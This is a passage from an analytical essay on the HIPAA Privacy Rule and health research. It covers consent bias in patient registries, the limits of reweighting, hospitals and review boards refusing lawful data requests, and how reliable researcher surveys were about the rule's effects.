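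At Michigan, the patients who consented after April 2003 were more likely to be older, married and white than those who did not, and less likely to have died within six months of their illness. Part of the difference in deaths may arise because patients who have died cannot return a form.

Even when most patients consent, the error can be serious if the outcome is rare. De Man and colleagues report that about 90 percent of New Zealand patients with invasive breast cancer agreed to join a national register. Cancer had spread to other parts of the body in only 3 percent of consenting patients, compared with 13 percent of the others. The formula gives a true figure of about 4 percent, so the register would understate the rate by roughly a quarter. Some of the non-consenting patients may never have received a form.

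The bias can also run the other way. In *Linking Evidence-Based Program Participant Data with Medicare Data*, Ritter, Ory and colleagues (2015) asked 616 older Americans on a course about living with chronic illness for access to their Medicare records. The 42 percent who consented had more illnesses than the rest. They had spent an average of 0.95 nights in hospital in the previous six months, compared with 0.67 for all 616, so a study of the consenters alone would overstate hospital use by about 40 percent. A few long stays can change such an average a lot, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The consenters had also attended more of the course, so they may have been more involved in their health care generally.

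Three studies found little bias, or bias only on some characteristics. In the Mayo Clinic trial, Beebe's team detected no difference between people who answered with the authorization form and those who answered without it, but the trial could have missed a moderate bias. If half the residents received each version, about 1,910 people answered without the form and 1,380 with it. For a symptom that 20 percent of people have, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 3 percentage points between the two groups. The form deterred about 28 percent of those who would otherwise have answered. By the formula, those people could have differed from the rest by up to 10 points, and the researchers could not have detected it.

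Knies, Burton and Sala (2012), in *Consenting to health record linkage*, studied the British Household Panel Survey, which interviews the same households every year. Interviewers asked 13,454 adults for permission to link their answers to health service records, and 41 percent signed. Of 20 measures of health, only diagnosed diabetes was associated with consent. People with diabetes were more likely to consent, and the information leaflet had mentioned diabetes by name. White people and young people were also more likely to consent, men were slightly more likely to, and people who had recently seen a family doctor were less likely to. Everyone in this comparison had just completed a 45-minute interview, so anyone too ill to do that was missing. This may be why health mattered so much less than in the stroke registry.

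Trevena's randomised comparison of opt-in and opt-out recruitment in Australia found no difference between the two groups of participants in age, sex, health or social position. But 75 percent of the opt-in participants wanted an active role in decisions about their care, compared with 45 percent of the opt-out participants. Opt-in recruitment would therefore have given a very misleading answer in a study of how patients like to make decisions, and comparing participants' ages and incomes would not have revealed the problem.

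For four of these comparisons the published figures are enough to work out the error:

| Study | Outcome | Share who consented | Consenters | Everyone else | True average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian stroke registry | Died in hospital | About 50% | 7% | 22% | 14.5% | −7.5 points |
| New Zealand cancer register | Cancer had spread | 90% | 3% | 13% | 4.0% | −1.0 point |
| Taiwan health survey | Illiterate | 88% | 7.7% | 15.6% | 8.6% | −0.9 points |
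| Ritter and colleagues | Nights in hospital | 42% | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.67 | +0.28 nights |

The Taiwanese figures come from Huang, Shih and colleagues (2007), in *Record linkage research and informed consent*, who asked 14,611 adults for access to their insurance records. Refusers were twice as likely as consenters to be illiterate, but only 12 percent refused, so the illiteracy rate among consenters was within one percentage point of the rate among everyone asked.

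De Man and colleagues conclude from their review that people who opt in are more often male, better educated, richer and healthier than those who do not, but very few studies support each part of that description. Of the four opt-in studies that compared men and women, one found a difference. Consenters were better educated in both studies that compared education, but one of those studies was missing education data for 47 percent of refusers and 18 percent of consenters. One of two studies found a difference in income. Consenters were older in one study, younger in two and no different in age in three.

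Other studies found different patterns. Steven Woolf and colleagues (2000) asked patients at an urban family practice in the US for permission to review their records, and 67 percent agreed. Women and African Americans were less likely to consent, but the patients who actively refused were better educated than those who agreed. In Britain white people consented more readily than others, whereas in Taiwan the indigenous minority was the group least likely to refuse. Researchers cannot safely assume that consenters in a new study will be healthier or richer than average, so they cannot correct for the difference by rule of thumb.

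### The dispute over how much it matters

*Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies covering 161,604 eligible patients, of whom 66.9 percent consented. Participants and non-participants differed on every outcome, but the differences had no consistent direction or size. Kho and colleagues concluded that these differences may threaten the validity of research that requires consent, and asked ethics boards to think carefully before requiring it.

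Rothstein and Shoben (2013) disagreed in *Does Consent Bias Research?*, arguing that researchers exaggerate the amount of consent bias, that common statistical methods can usually account for it, and that any remaining bias is worth accepting for the sake of ethical research. The same issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics* carried several replies. One was a review of the evidence by Khaled El Emam and colleagues, which de Man and colleagues cite, along with the review by Kho and colleagues, as a reason for concern. Groenwold, van der Graaf and van Delden (2013) titled their reply *How and when does consent bias research?*, a question that is easier to answer than whether consent biases research in general.

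Rothstein and Shoben are right that a statistically significant difference between consenters and refusers may have almost no effect on the result, as in Taiwan. They mention that in five months of 2009, when Texas used an opt-out system for newborns, parents opted out for 6,900 of 240,000 children, or 2.9 percent. Even if those children differed from the others by 15 points, as the two groups of stroke patients did, the error would be 0.4 points.

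The argument is weaker when consent rates are lower. In one of their examples, 90 percent of exercisers and 60 percent of non-exercisers consent to a study. If half the population exercises, exercisers will make up 60 percent of those who consent, an error of 10 points. This error may matter less to a study that compares groups, where similar errors can partly cancel, than to one that needs to know how common exercise is.

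Their claim that the bias is acceptable is a value judgement, which the formula cannot settle. It is hardest to defend when the missing people are the sickest, because the research is usually meant to help them. Whether statistical methods can account for the bias is a factual question that depends on what the researchers know about the missing people.

### How to check a particular study

Suppose the epidemiologist studying blood thinners gets authorization from 3,000 of the 5,000 patients, and 4 percent of the 3,000 had serious bleeding within thirty days. The rate among the other 2,000 might be higher or lower.

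The epidemiologist should first find out why each patient is missing, because combining those who refused with those who did not answer, had moved or had died can hide a difference. In the Medicare study, people who refused had spent an average of 0.30 nights in hospital, while people who did not respond had spent 0.98, about the same as those who consented.

The next step is to compare the hospital's existing records on the 3,000 and the 2,000, such as age, sex, other illnesses and length of stay. Hospital staff can do this and hand over only the totals. A large difference is a warning, but a close match is only weakly reassuring because the trait that matters may not be in the records, as in Trevena's trial. Knies and colleagues note that willingness to take risks and community-mindedness also affect consent, and hospitals don't record either.

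Comparing outcomes is much more informative, but it requires access to the records of people who did not consent. A review board that would not waive authorization for all 2,000 charts might waive it for a random sample of 200, perhaps leaving out patients who had explicitly refused. If 8 percent of those 200 had bled, the estimate for everyone would be 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6 percent. With 200 charts, the 8 percent is uncertain by almost 4 points either way, but it applies to only 40 percent of the patients, so it adds about 1.5 points of uncertainty to the total.

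If the board allows no access, the epidemiologist can still calculate how different the missing patients would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose doctors would stop prescribing the drug if more than 6 percent of patients bled. The overall rate reaches 6 percent if 9 percent of the missing patients bled, since 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6. That is a little over twice the 4 percent rate among those who consented. In the Canadian registry, unenrolled patients died at three times the rate of enrolled ones, so the epidemiologist could not rule out a difference that large. Meng recommends using similar studies where researchers could measure the bias to judge how much is plausible in a new one.

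### When reweighting works and when it fails

Reweighting means counting some consenters more heavily than others so that the sample resembles the whole population. The usual weight is one divided by the consent rate of the person's group. If a fifth of a group consented, each of its consenters counts as five people.

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 stroke patients, 600 are alert when they arrive and 400 are not. Five percent of the alert patients and 30 percent of the others die, which makes 150 deaths, or 15 percent of all patients. If 70 percent of the alert patients enrol in a study but only 20 percent of the others do, the study has 420 alert patients and 80 others.

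If the enrolled patients in each group die at the same rate as the rest of their group, the study records 45 deaths among 500 people, or 9 percent. Reweighting gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 15 percent, the true rate. This works because alertness was the only reason enrolment and death were related, and the researchers had recorded it.

Now suppose that the non-alert patients who enrolled were mostly those who recovered enough to sign a form, and only 15 percent of them died. The unweighted death rate is 6.6 percent. Reweighting raises it to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 percent, but the true rate for all patients is still 15 percent.

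| | Enrolled patients are typical of their group | Enrolled patients who were not alert are healthier than their group |
|---|---|---|
| Before reweighting | 9.0% | 6.6% |
| After reweighting | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| True death rate | 15.0% | 15.0% |

In the right-hand column, reweighting removes less than a third of the error, and researchers could not tell from the enrolled patients' data which column applies to their study. To find out, they would need to know how many of the unenrolled patients died, which would make the weights unnecessary.

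Mistakes in the consent rates also distort the estimate, particularly in groups where few people consent. In the left-hand column, if the researchers believed that 10 percent of the patients who were not alert had enrolled, when in fact 20 percent had, they would count each one who enrolled as ten people instead of five, and the estimate would be 19 percent. Meng points out that researchers never know these rates exactly when people select themselves, so weighting often reduces the error but does not bring it down to that of a random sample. Even when weighting works, it makes the estimate less precise. With weights of 5 for some patients and 1.4 for others, the 500 enrolled patients give an estimate about as precise as 350 with equal weights would.

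*Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) proposes combining a large self-selected sample with a separate survey. A small random survey can show which kinds of people the large sample lacks, so the sample can be weighted more accurately. This helps only with characteristics that the survey measured.

Weighting cannot correct for a group in which nobody consented. If none of the patients who arrived unconscious and without relatives enrolled, the study has no similar patients to count more heavily. Researchers then have to obtain those patients' charts through a waiver or limit their conclusions to patients who were able to consent.

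## How to tell what the law requires from what institutions impose

A hospital may lawfully refuse a researcher who holds a valid waiver, so a refusal does not show whether the law forbade the study or the hospital chose not to take part.

Researchers can separate legal requirements from institutional ones by sending the same protocol to many hospitals. They first check the text of the Privacy Rule to confirm that a hospital could lawfully approve the protocol. If some hospitals approve it and others refuse, the difference comes from the hospitals, because the same federal rule binds all of them. The hospitals should be in one state, since the Privacy Rule leaves stricter state privacy laws in force. The test cannot detect caution that every hospital shares. If all of them refuse a lawful protocol, only the text of the rule shows that the law did not require them to.

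### One protocol, many hospitals

Newgard and colleagues (2005) sent the same protocol to 27 hospitals for a study in Los Angeles County. The study tested a method of identifying children seriously injured in car crashes and changed nobody's treatment. The National Academies judged that it clearly qualified for a waiver. Six hospitals refused to take part, and the median time to approval at the other 21 was 118 days.

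Hospitals can refuse a study for reasons unrelated to privacy, such as a shortage of staff. Newgard's team therefore looked back at a trial from before the Privacy Rule, which had tested emergency treatment for children who needed help breathing. That trial was riskier and also went ahead without consent, yet all 27 hospitals had approved it unchanged. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Six hospitals answered differently on the two studies, and if each had been equally likely to refuse either one, the probability that all six would refuse the new one was 1 in 64.

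The comparison is weaker evidence that HIPAA caused the refusals. A hospital may care more about a trial of a treatment than about a study of charts, and boards' work had changed in the meantime. *Effect of HIPAA Privacy Rule on Research Studies* (Linet, 2004) listed growing requirements for research on people since 2000 alongside the costs of HIPAA. Newgard's team believed the Privacy Rule was largely responsible but accepted that they could not prove it.

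Lydon-Rochelle and Holt's *HIPAA transition* (2004) gives more direct evidence of why institutions require more than the law does. The researchers needed medical records from 19 hospitals near the University of Washington to check the accuracy of birth records. The Privacy Rule lets a hospital rely on a waiver granted by another institution's board. The researchers encouraged the hospitals to rely on the university's approval, but none did. Ten used expedited review, in which the board's chair or one member reads the protocol. The other nine required review by the full committee and gave HIPAA's civil and criminal penalties as their main reason. All 19 had different forms and procedures.

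Ten of the hospitals reviewing the same study thought an expedited review was enough, which suggests that the law did not require the other nine to do more. A second review is not over-cautious in itself, since a hospital may have good reason to check what outsiders will do with its charts. The rule was also new, and some hospitals might have become less strict later.

Comparing the data a hospital sends with the text of the rule can also reveal over-caution. Kompanje and Maas (2006) compared the screening logs that American and European hospitals kept for one trial of a brain injury drug. Every European hospital recorded patients' ages, but only 5 of the 15 American ones did. The other ten recorded only whether the patient met the entry criteria. Even the safe harbor method allows exact ages up to 89, so the rule did not require those ten hospitals to withhold them. Five American hospitals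 also left out the date and time of injury, which is easier to defend because safe harbor does require removing dates.

Roberta Ness, an epidemiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, used a version of the test in a 2007 survey of 1,527 epidemiologists. She described five studies that a board could have approved without patients' permission, either unconditionally or with a waiver. Depending on the study, 4.7 to 33.8 percent of respondents expected their own board to reject it, 4.9 to 33.8 percent expected unconditional approval, and 13.3 to 26.7 percent did not know.

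These are predictions by researchers, most of whom thought the rule had made their work harder. No board saw the five studies. The spread could mean that boards differ or that researchers misjudge their boards, as Ness acknowledged. According to the University of Pittsburgh, Ness believed that boards do differ, with some carrying on as before and others nearly stopping research. A mistaken prediction can also stop a study. MDedge reports that 11 percent of respondents had thought of a study but never submitted it because they expected a refusal under the Privacy Rule.

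### One hospital that changed its policy

The same reasoning works for one institution over time, if its policy changes while the law stays the same. Ness was recruiting pregnant women at a Pittsburgh maternity hospital for a study of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Before the rule, researchers found eligible women by reading maternity records. The hospital then changed its policy four times:

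| Period | Hospital's policy | Women recruited per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | Researchers could read maternity records | 12.4 |
| Four months of 2002 | No recruitment while the hospital decided how to apply the coming rule | 0 |
| April–September 2003 | No waivers | 2.5 |
| October 2003–May 2004 | Waivers to read records | 5.7 |
| June 2004 | Waivers withdrawn | 3.3 |

The law's text did not change across the last three periods, so it cannot explain why recruitment more than doubled and then fell by two-fifths. Relias Media's *Inconsistent interpretation of HIPAA creates research recruitment barrier* reports that without a waiver, the researchers could see only the records of women who had joined a research registry, about 10 percent of the total, and depended on doctors to refer the others. They lost the waiver in June 2004 because the hospital's board merged with the university's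 main board, and later got it back.

The last figure is the least certain because it covers a single month, in which about 14 women joined, compared with about 24 at the previous rate. A fall that large is unlikely to happen by chance, and it came immediately after the waiver was lost.

Without waivers, the study recruited 9.9 fewer women a week than it had before the rule, and waivers restored only 3.2 of those. Some of the remaining 6.7 probably reflects the hospital's condition, attached to the waiver, that a woman's own health care provider get her agreement before researchers could approach her. Some of the rest of the drop may be unrelated to privacy, since the earlier figure comes from the study's first phase and the later ones from its second.

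The four-month halt came in 2002, before hospitals had to comply. A review board at the University of Wisconsin also tightened its practice in advance. O'Herrin and colleagues (2004) studied applications to use medical records without full review by the board. In 2001 the board received 103 applications and approved 89 percent without changes. In a later period ending in March 2003, a few weeks before the compliance date, it received 199 and approved 59 percent without changes. It sent 31 to the full committee, and researchers abandoned 24 of those.

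The 77 percent abandonment rate covers only the applications sent to full review. The 24 abandoned studies were 12 percent of all 199 applications. O'Herrin's team did not find out why researchers gave up or whether the studies were any good. The law required some of the extra work, because the Privacy Rule covers many studies of existing records that the Common Rule exempts, and the board had to prepare for that. But the National Academies found no evidence that full review of these studies, mostly chart reviews, was justified or protected patients.

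### The Bay Area cancer registry

California requires hospitals to report cancer cases to a state registry, and the Privacy Rule allows such reports without patients' permission. After the rule took effect, 17 hospitals in the San Francisco Bay Area still restricted the registry's access to patient data. The National Academies attribute this to the hospitals' overly conservative reading of the rule.

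The hospitals said they were still obeying the reporting law. According to California Healthline's *Bay Area Hospitals, Researchers Debate Privacy Policies for State Cancer Registry*, they continued to report cases within the six months the state allowed. They had stopped giving rapid access, which let registry staff read all of a hospital's pathology reports soon after diagnosis to find patients while they were well enough to contact. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was the first to stop, and its officials said the Privacy Rule did not allow "unfettered access" to records.

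Their argument had some basis, because the rule requires hospitals to limit most disclosures to the minimum necessary, and registry staff were reading the reports of people who turned out not to have cancer. But the staff could not find the cancers without reading the reports, and the state health department maintained that the registry's daily work complied with HIPAA. In December 2004, after about two years of dispute, the university agreed to restore access with a few minor changes. If minor changes were enough, the university could have made them at the start instead of cutting off access.

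The delay mattered most for the deadliest cancers. John Wiencke, who studied brain tumours at UCSF, said, "We study a disease that kills you in three months." Patients who are still alive when a six-month report arrives have survived unusually long, so a study that recruits only them is biased in the same way as a stroke registry that misses patients who die. Researchers also nearly abandoned a study of why African Americans in the area have a higher risk of lung cancer. Dennis Deapen, who directed the Los Angeles cancer registry, told Relias Media that the studies could never recover the cases they had missed.

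Some who had defended the hospitals welcomed the dispute's effect on privacy. Rory Jaffe, who was in charge of privacy at another of the university's hospitals, says in California Healthline's *University of California Hospitals, DHS Reach Agreement on Release of Data* that it was good that HIPAA had made people think about patient privacy.

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, also restricted cancer registries by requiring each state to sign a directive with privacy standards stricter than the Privacy Rule's. Some states could not meet the standards and refused to sign, which made national cancer statistics less representative. Unlike the Bay Area hospitals, the department could have read the law correctly and still set these standards as its own policy.

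### Why hospitals refuse lawful requests

If a hospital releases records and something goes wrong, the hospital faces the penalty, the publicity and the angry patients. If the study succeeds, most of the benefit goes to future patients elsewhere. A hospital that considers only its own interests will approve a request when

*b* > *pL* + *c*

A hospital that counts only its own costs and benefits should share data for a study if the study's benefit to the hospital exceeds the cost of reviewing the request and preparing the data, plus the expected cost of a privacy violation. Suppose the review and preparation cost $1,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation that would cost the hospital $500,000. The total expected cost is $1,500. If the hospital gains nothing from an outsider's study, it should refuse, even if the findings would be worth $1 million to patients in general.

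Review costs alone would be enough to make the hospital behave this way, even if it didn't overestimate the danger. Board members have a similar incentive, since they may be blamed for a leak from a study they approved but will rarely be blamed for a discovery that was missed because they rejected one. The Privacy Rule does little to correct this. *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* recounts that federal advisory bodies recommended a public-benefit requirement, which never became part of the rule.

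GAO's *Health Information* (2004), a review of the rule's first year based on interviews with 23 national organisations, supports both parts of this explanation. The organisations often attributed hospitals' and doctors' reluctance to share data to fear of liability and the work of recording each disclosure in case a patient asked for a list. Some doctors stopped contributing to cancer research registries because of the record-keeping. Smaller practices and rural hospitals, which had fewer staff, were especially reluctant to help with research.

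In a 2007 survey of 396 principal investigators by AcademyHealth, a society for health services researchers, 16 percent said that fear of penalties had stopped an institution from giving them data. Another 24 percent said that the institution had considered the penalties but released the data anyway. Nearly 30 percent did not know whether penalties had made a difference.

In both the Pittsburgh and Wisconsin cases, the board restricted its own institution's researchers, although the formula would predict that hospitals are more generous to them because they bring in grants and prestige. This suggests that grants and prestige are not enough to prevent caution, possibly because the people who decide on privacy rarely benefit from the grants.

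#### What HHS has punished

In 2003, civil penalties under HIPAA were capped at $100 per violation, or $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement. People who knowingly misused records could go to prison. HHS had said that the penalties in the statute were too weak to protect patients fully, and Congress raised them in 2009.

HHS was also slow to impose penalties, since its policy was to seek compliance first and punish only if that failed. GAO reports that HHS received 5,648 complaints in the first year and closed about 2,700 of them. Nearly two-thirds of the closed cases fell outside the rule, for instance because the organisation was not a covered entity. In about half of the rest, HHS found no violation. This leaves around 450 cases, or one in six of those closed, in which a hospital, insurer or other covered entity may have broken the rule. GAO does not say how many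 involved research.

Two of the best-known later cases involving research institutions were about lost or stolen equipment. In 2016 HHS announced a $3.9 million settlement with the Feinstein Institute for Medical Research in New York, after the theft of a laptop that held the records of about 13,000 patients and research participants. HHS also fined the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas $4.3 million over a stolen laptop and two lost memory drives, none of them encrypted. The centre argued that the rule did not protect the data because they were for research. A federal appeals court threw out the fine in 2021. Neither case was about a board granting a waiver or a hospital relying on another institution's board.

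The nine hospitals in Washington that cited penalties were therefore worried about a decision that HHS was unlikely to punish if they made it in good faith. They could not have known this in 2003, when there was no record of enforcement. A low number of penalties is also weak evidence that caution was unnecessary, because caution may have prevented some violations.

Cautious boards still could not prevent the kind of loss that led to the two large cases. In 2007 thieves took a server from UCSF, the hospital that had led the restrictions on the cancer registry. According to UCSF (2007), the server held information about participants in cancer studies, and UCSF's own staff used it for data analysis. Keeping the registry's staff away from pathology reports would not have protected those participants, but encryption might have.

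### Where the rule was unclear

Hospitals can reply that they were trying to obey a law that was hard to understand, not adding to it. Mark Barnes, a lawyer who advised on research, says in Relias Media's *HIPAA regulations still confuse and confound* that the Privacy Rule was laid over existing research regulations and was not designed to be consistent with them. GAO heard the same complaint from research organisations, which also said that HHS had not made clear when a health survey counted as research and when as a hospital's ordinary operations.

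The rule caused delays even within HHS. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the HHS agency that runs Medicare, received about 1,000 requests for research data a year. It stopped approving them for about six months while it worked out procedures to comply with the rule, a pause that would have held up about 500 requests. Since HHS wrote the rule, it is hard to blame the delay on ignorance or on fear of an unfamiliar regulator.

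The Pittsburgh study shows how much can depend on "practicably", a word HHS had left undefined in the waiver criteria. Ness's team still recruited 2.5 women a week without waivers, so the study was possible, but at that rate it would have taken about five times as long as before the rule. A board that refused the waiver may have been applying the criterion as it understood it, but granting the waiver was probably closer to the rule's purpose.

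Despite this ambiguity, the rule clearly allows a hospital to rely on another institution's waiver and to include the ages of patients under 90 in de-identified data. Hospitals that refused to do these things were making a choice the law did not require. Refusals can therefore most fairly be called over-cautious where the text is clear, and are much harder to classify if they depended on the meaning of "practicably" or on the line between research and public health.

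Caution caused by confusion should also fade as people learn the rule, while caution caused by incentives should persist. The evidence is mixed. Hospital and medical associations told GAO that confusion had decreased by 2004. But in a survey of researchers at 15 health care organisations in 2007 and 2008, 54 percent of those who worked on multicentre studies said different boards had raised different concerns about the same protocol. Four of 11 boards in the same network required privacy training for every investigator on a study, including those at other institutions, though the Privacy Rule does not require this.

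Some of this later caution came from a gap in the rules. The older Common Rule let boards exempt certain studies of existing records from review. According to *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, institutions were reluctant to use this exemption because it did not mention HIPAA, and chose expedited review instead. The revised Common Rule of 2018 added an exemption for records that HIPAA already protects, which gave boards clear text to rely on.

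## How strong the evidence is that the rule reduced research

After 2003 some hospitals and review boards refused or delayed studies that the Privacy Rule allowed. It is harder to establish that the rule reduced American health research as a whole. The evidence cited most often for that claim is what researchers said when asked.

Roberta Ness, whose own study of pregnant women in Pittsburgh had lost recruits, ran the largest survey limited to active researchers. In *Influence of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research* (Ness 2007), she asked 1,527 epidemiologists to rate the rule's effects from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal). Sixty-eight percent gave a 4 or 5 for how much harder it had made research. Only 26 percent thought it had done a great deal for confidentiality, and 11 percent thought it had strengthened public trust. The Associated Press, in *Privacy rule takes its toll on research*,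 reported the result as a "chilling effect on medical research". The survey measured epidemiologists' opinions of the rule, not how much research they did.

Other groups surveyed researchers at about the same time. The HMO Research Network, which links 15 research centres inside health care systems, questioned its investigators and the administrators of its review boards. AcademyHealth questioned its members, and the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology together questioned theirs. The questions differed, so the last two columns are only roughly comparable:

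| Who answered | Invited | Answers analysed | Effect on research | Privacy or confidentiality improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiologists (Ness) | 10,347 email addresses | 1,527 | 68% said much harder | 26% |
| HMO network investigators | 235 | 89 | 60% had difficulty | 59% |
| HMO network board administrators | 15 | 11 | 63% said harder | 90% |
| AcademyHealth members | 3,461 | 396 | 75% had a negative experience | No figure |
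| Heart specialists | 18,261 | 656 | 79% said it took longer | 44% |

### What the surveys can and cannot support

The National Academies pointed out that people in different fields and institutions reported the same problems, which makes it unlikely that a few unusually strict hospitals account for all the complaints. But repeating the surveys does not remove the bias they share, because researchers everywhere dislike paperwork and those with a bad experience have more reason to answer.

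For most of the surveys, nobody can calculate what share of eligible researchers responded. Thirteen societies sent Ness's questionnaire to 10,347 addresses, but many epidemiologists belong to more than one society, so the number of people who received it is smaller and unknown. About 2,800 people opened it. AcademyHealth heard from 696 of its 3,461 members, or 20 percent, and kept the 396 who led studies, but it did not know how many of the members who didn't answer also led studies. The heart associations got answers from 3.6 percent of their members. Many members were practising doctors who did no research, and only 61 percent of those who answered had applied to a review board since the rule took effect.

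The survey of HMO network investigators is the easiest to check because the number of people invited is known. Of the 235 invited, 89 answered, or 38 percent (the National Academies give 43 percent), and 60 percent of those who answered reported difficulty. The share among everyone invited would be 23 percent if no nonrespondents had difficulty and 85 percent if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but if nonrespondents had difficulty half as often as respondents, the share would be about 41 percent, less than half of those invited.

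In one respect Ness understates the rule's effect on research, because it counted only epidemiologists who had applied to a review board since the rule took effect. That left out anyone who had given up research on people altogether. This group is probably small, since few epidemiologists can avoid review boards for long.

Many of those involved also had an interest in the result. The Institute of Medicine committee that was reviewing the rule commissioned both Ness's survey and the HMO network's, and AcademyHealth ran its own survey to inform the committee. Ness was an adviser to the committee, according to the University of Pittsburgh. HIPAA Regulatory Alert's *Are HIPAA privacy changes coming?* reported that Ness hoped the committee would recommend changes to the legislation, the guidance or both. Nearly everyone surveyed would have gained from a looser rule, though that does not make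 their answers false.

The board administrators had less to gain than the investigators, so their answers are a useful check. They were happier with the rule than the investigators were, and more of them found it easy to work within than did not, but seven of the 11 said it had made research more difficult. Eleven people are too few to settle the question, but their complaints carry more weight because they apply the rule.

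Small differences in wording changed the survey answers a great deal. In the heart survey, 44 percent said the rule had increased confidentiality, but only 14 percent said patients' privacy was better protected than before, although the two questions are nearly the same. Similarly, the gap between Ness's 26 percent and the HMO network's 59 percent may partly arise because Ness's figure counts only respondents who chose the top two points of a five-point scale. Each of these percentages therefore partly reflects how the question was worded, not just the rule's effect on privacy.

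The most useful survey answers are about events rather than opinions of the rule. HMO network investigators said that complying took a median of 20 extra staff hours and two extra rounds with the review board, and 12 percent said it took 100 hours or more. In the AcademyHealth survey, three-quarters of the researchers disliked the rule, while 13 percent said that a board had stopped a study of theirs out of concern about it. Ten percent had thought of or developed a study but never submitted it because they expected a refusal.

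Even those figures do not give the share of studies lost. If each of AcademyHealth's 396 investigators had proposed five studies since 2003, and the 13 percent had each lost one, about 51 of 1,980 studies would have been lost, or 2.6 percent. The loss could still be serious if the stopped studies were the important ones, but nobody asked how important they were.

### Other things that changed around 2003

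Review boards were getting busier before the rule. The Institute of Medicine reported in 2002 that their workload was growing steadily and becoming more complicated. At the University of Wisconsin, the board sent none of its medical records studies to the full committee in 1999 and 2000. It sent 7 percent after the university introduced a standard application procedure in 2001, and 16 percent in the final period, as it moved to comply with the Privacy Rule. Nearly half of the increase therefore came before the period that the researchers attributed to HIPAA.

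Review boards can also slow a study for reasons that have little to do with privacy law. Greene and colleagues (2006) submitted one questionnaire, about how patients fared after preventive mastectomy, to six boards. All six asked for changes, and settling them took two to eight rounds at each site. The researchers were never able to use the same method at every site, and the response rate among living patients ranged from 41 percent at one site to 71 percent at another. They were not studying HIPAA. The National Academies thought the rule had probably contributed, but a research team with this experience in 2006 might well have blamed HIPAA in a 2007 survey.

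Another possible cause is that people were becoming less willing to answer surveys in general. This could affect before-and-after comparisons and researchers' impressions that recruitment had become harder over several years. It does not explain the 62-point fall at the Michigan heart registry, which happened as soon as the registry changed its method. It also cannot explain differences between groups in the randomised trials, because it applied equally to people who got the authorization form and people who did not.

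Some of the early trouble also came from adjusting to a new rule. The Association of American Medical Colleges opened its survey on the day hospitals had to comply and collected 331 reports of problems. The National Cancer Advisory Board collected its 89 responses the same year. Researchers were still complaining in 2007 and 2008, which the National Academies took as a sign that the difficulties had lasted. They may have, but the later surveys generally covered the whole period since 2003, so someone who had a terrible first year and a tolerable fourth could truthfully report that the rule had made research harder. No one surveyed the same researchers again to see whether their answers had changed.

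### Why national figures cannot settle it

Comparing the number of studies, papers or grants before and after 2003 does not isolate the rule's effect, because the rule took effect for almost every hospital on the same day. Its effect cannot be separated from the effects of other national changes in that year or soon after, and there is no unaffected group of American hospitals to compare. For this reason, *Can Health Care Information Technology Save Babies?* (2011), a study of medical privacy laws by the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, did not use HIPAA.

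Several other large changes happened at about that time. The budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, doubled between 1998 and 2003 and then stopped growing, so grants became harder to win just as the rule came in. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials whose sponsors had not registered them in advance, so the number of registered trials rose sharply regardless of how much research was being done. Papers also appear years after their studies begin. A rise or fall in any of these series therefore would not show whether the rule reduced research.

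The total cost is just as uncertain. In December 2000 HHS expected the research provisions to cost more than $40 million in the first year and $585 million over ten years. Its 2002 revision lowered those estimates by $10 million and $146 million, to roughly $30 million and $440 million. According to the National Academies, as of 2009 nobody had measured or estimated the actual total since the rule took effect.

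The available evidence is a set of local accounts. The team running one clinical trial at the University of Pittsburgh logged staff hours before and after the rule. Updating work logs took 75 more hours a month and HIPAA tasks took 77 more, which together added 70 percent to the base workload. The team did not work out which parts of the rule caused the extra hours. Johns Hopkins University, which had to test nearly 26,000 staff on the rule, estimated that compliance cost it about $2 million a year.

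A few studies stopped altogether. For more than 25 years, researchers at the University of Minnesota had used the medical records of more than 40,000 people to follow heart attacks and the use of cholesterol-lowering drugs. After the Privacy Rule, they could not get a waiver of authorization, so they suspended data collection and decided not to apply for more funding. Minnesota's own consent law could also explain this, but the project had continued for years under that law, so the timing suggests that the cause was the new rule or the university's interpretation of it. The National Academies attributed the suspension to the university's interpretation.

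A better national test could compare states that had strict medical privacy laws before 2003 with states that had weak ones. The federal rule changed less for hospitals in the strict states, so if it reduced research, the number of records studies should have fallen further in the weak states. Other economists have used differences between states in a similar way, but to study computers rather than research.

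### What state privacy laws did to electronic records

Miller and Tucker (2008), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, studied whether state laws that restrict hospitals from disclosing patient information slowed the spread of electronic medical records. About half the states had such laws by 2002, and 15 of the 19 changes to them between 1996 and 2002 loosened protection. They matched the laws to the adoption decisions of 2,910 hospitals and estimated that privacy protection reduced adoption by 24 percent.

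States that pass privacy laws may differ from others in ways that also affect hospitals' use of computers, such as wealth or education. Miller and Tucker therefore used only the differences in law that they could predict from residents' taste for privacy, measured by sign-ups to a national list for blocking sales calls and by opposition to national identity cards. These predictors, which economists call instruments, give the right answer only if they affect hospitals' use of computers only through the law. That may not be true, because patients who dislike sales calls may also dislike electronic records, and hospitals may take this into account with or without a law. If so, the 24 percent estimate is too high.

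Miller and Tucker's explanation for the effect is more persuasive than their estimate of its size. A large benefit of electronic records is that hospitals can exchange them. In states without privacy laws, one hospital's adoption raised a neighbouring hospital's probability of adopting by about 7 percent. In states with such laws, the effect was tiny and statistically insignificant. The laws also had no detectable effect on the adoption of software that hospitals do not use to share data, as one would expect if the laws worked by making exchange less attractive.

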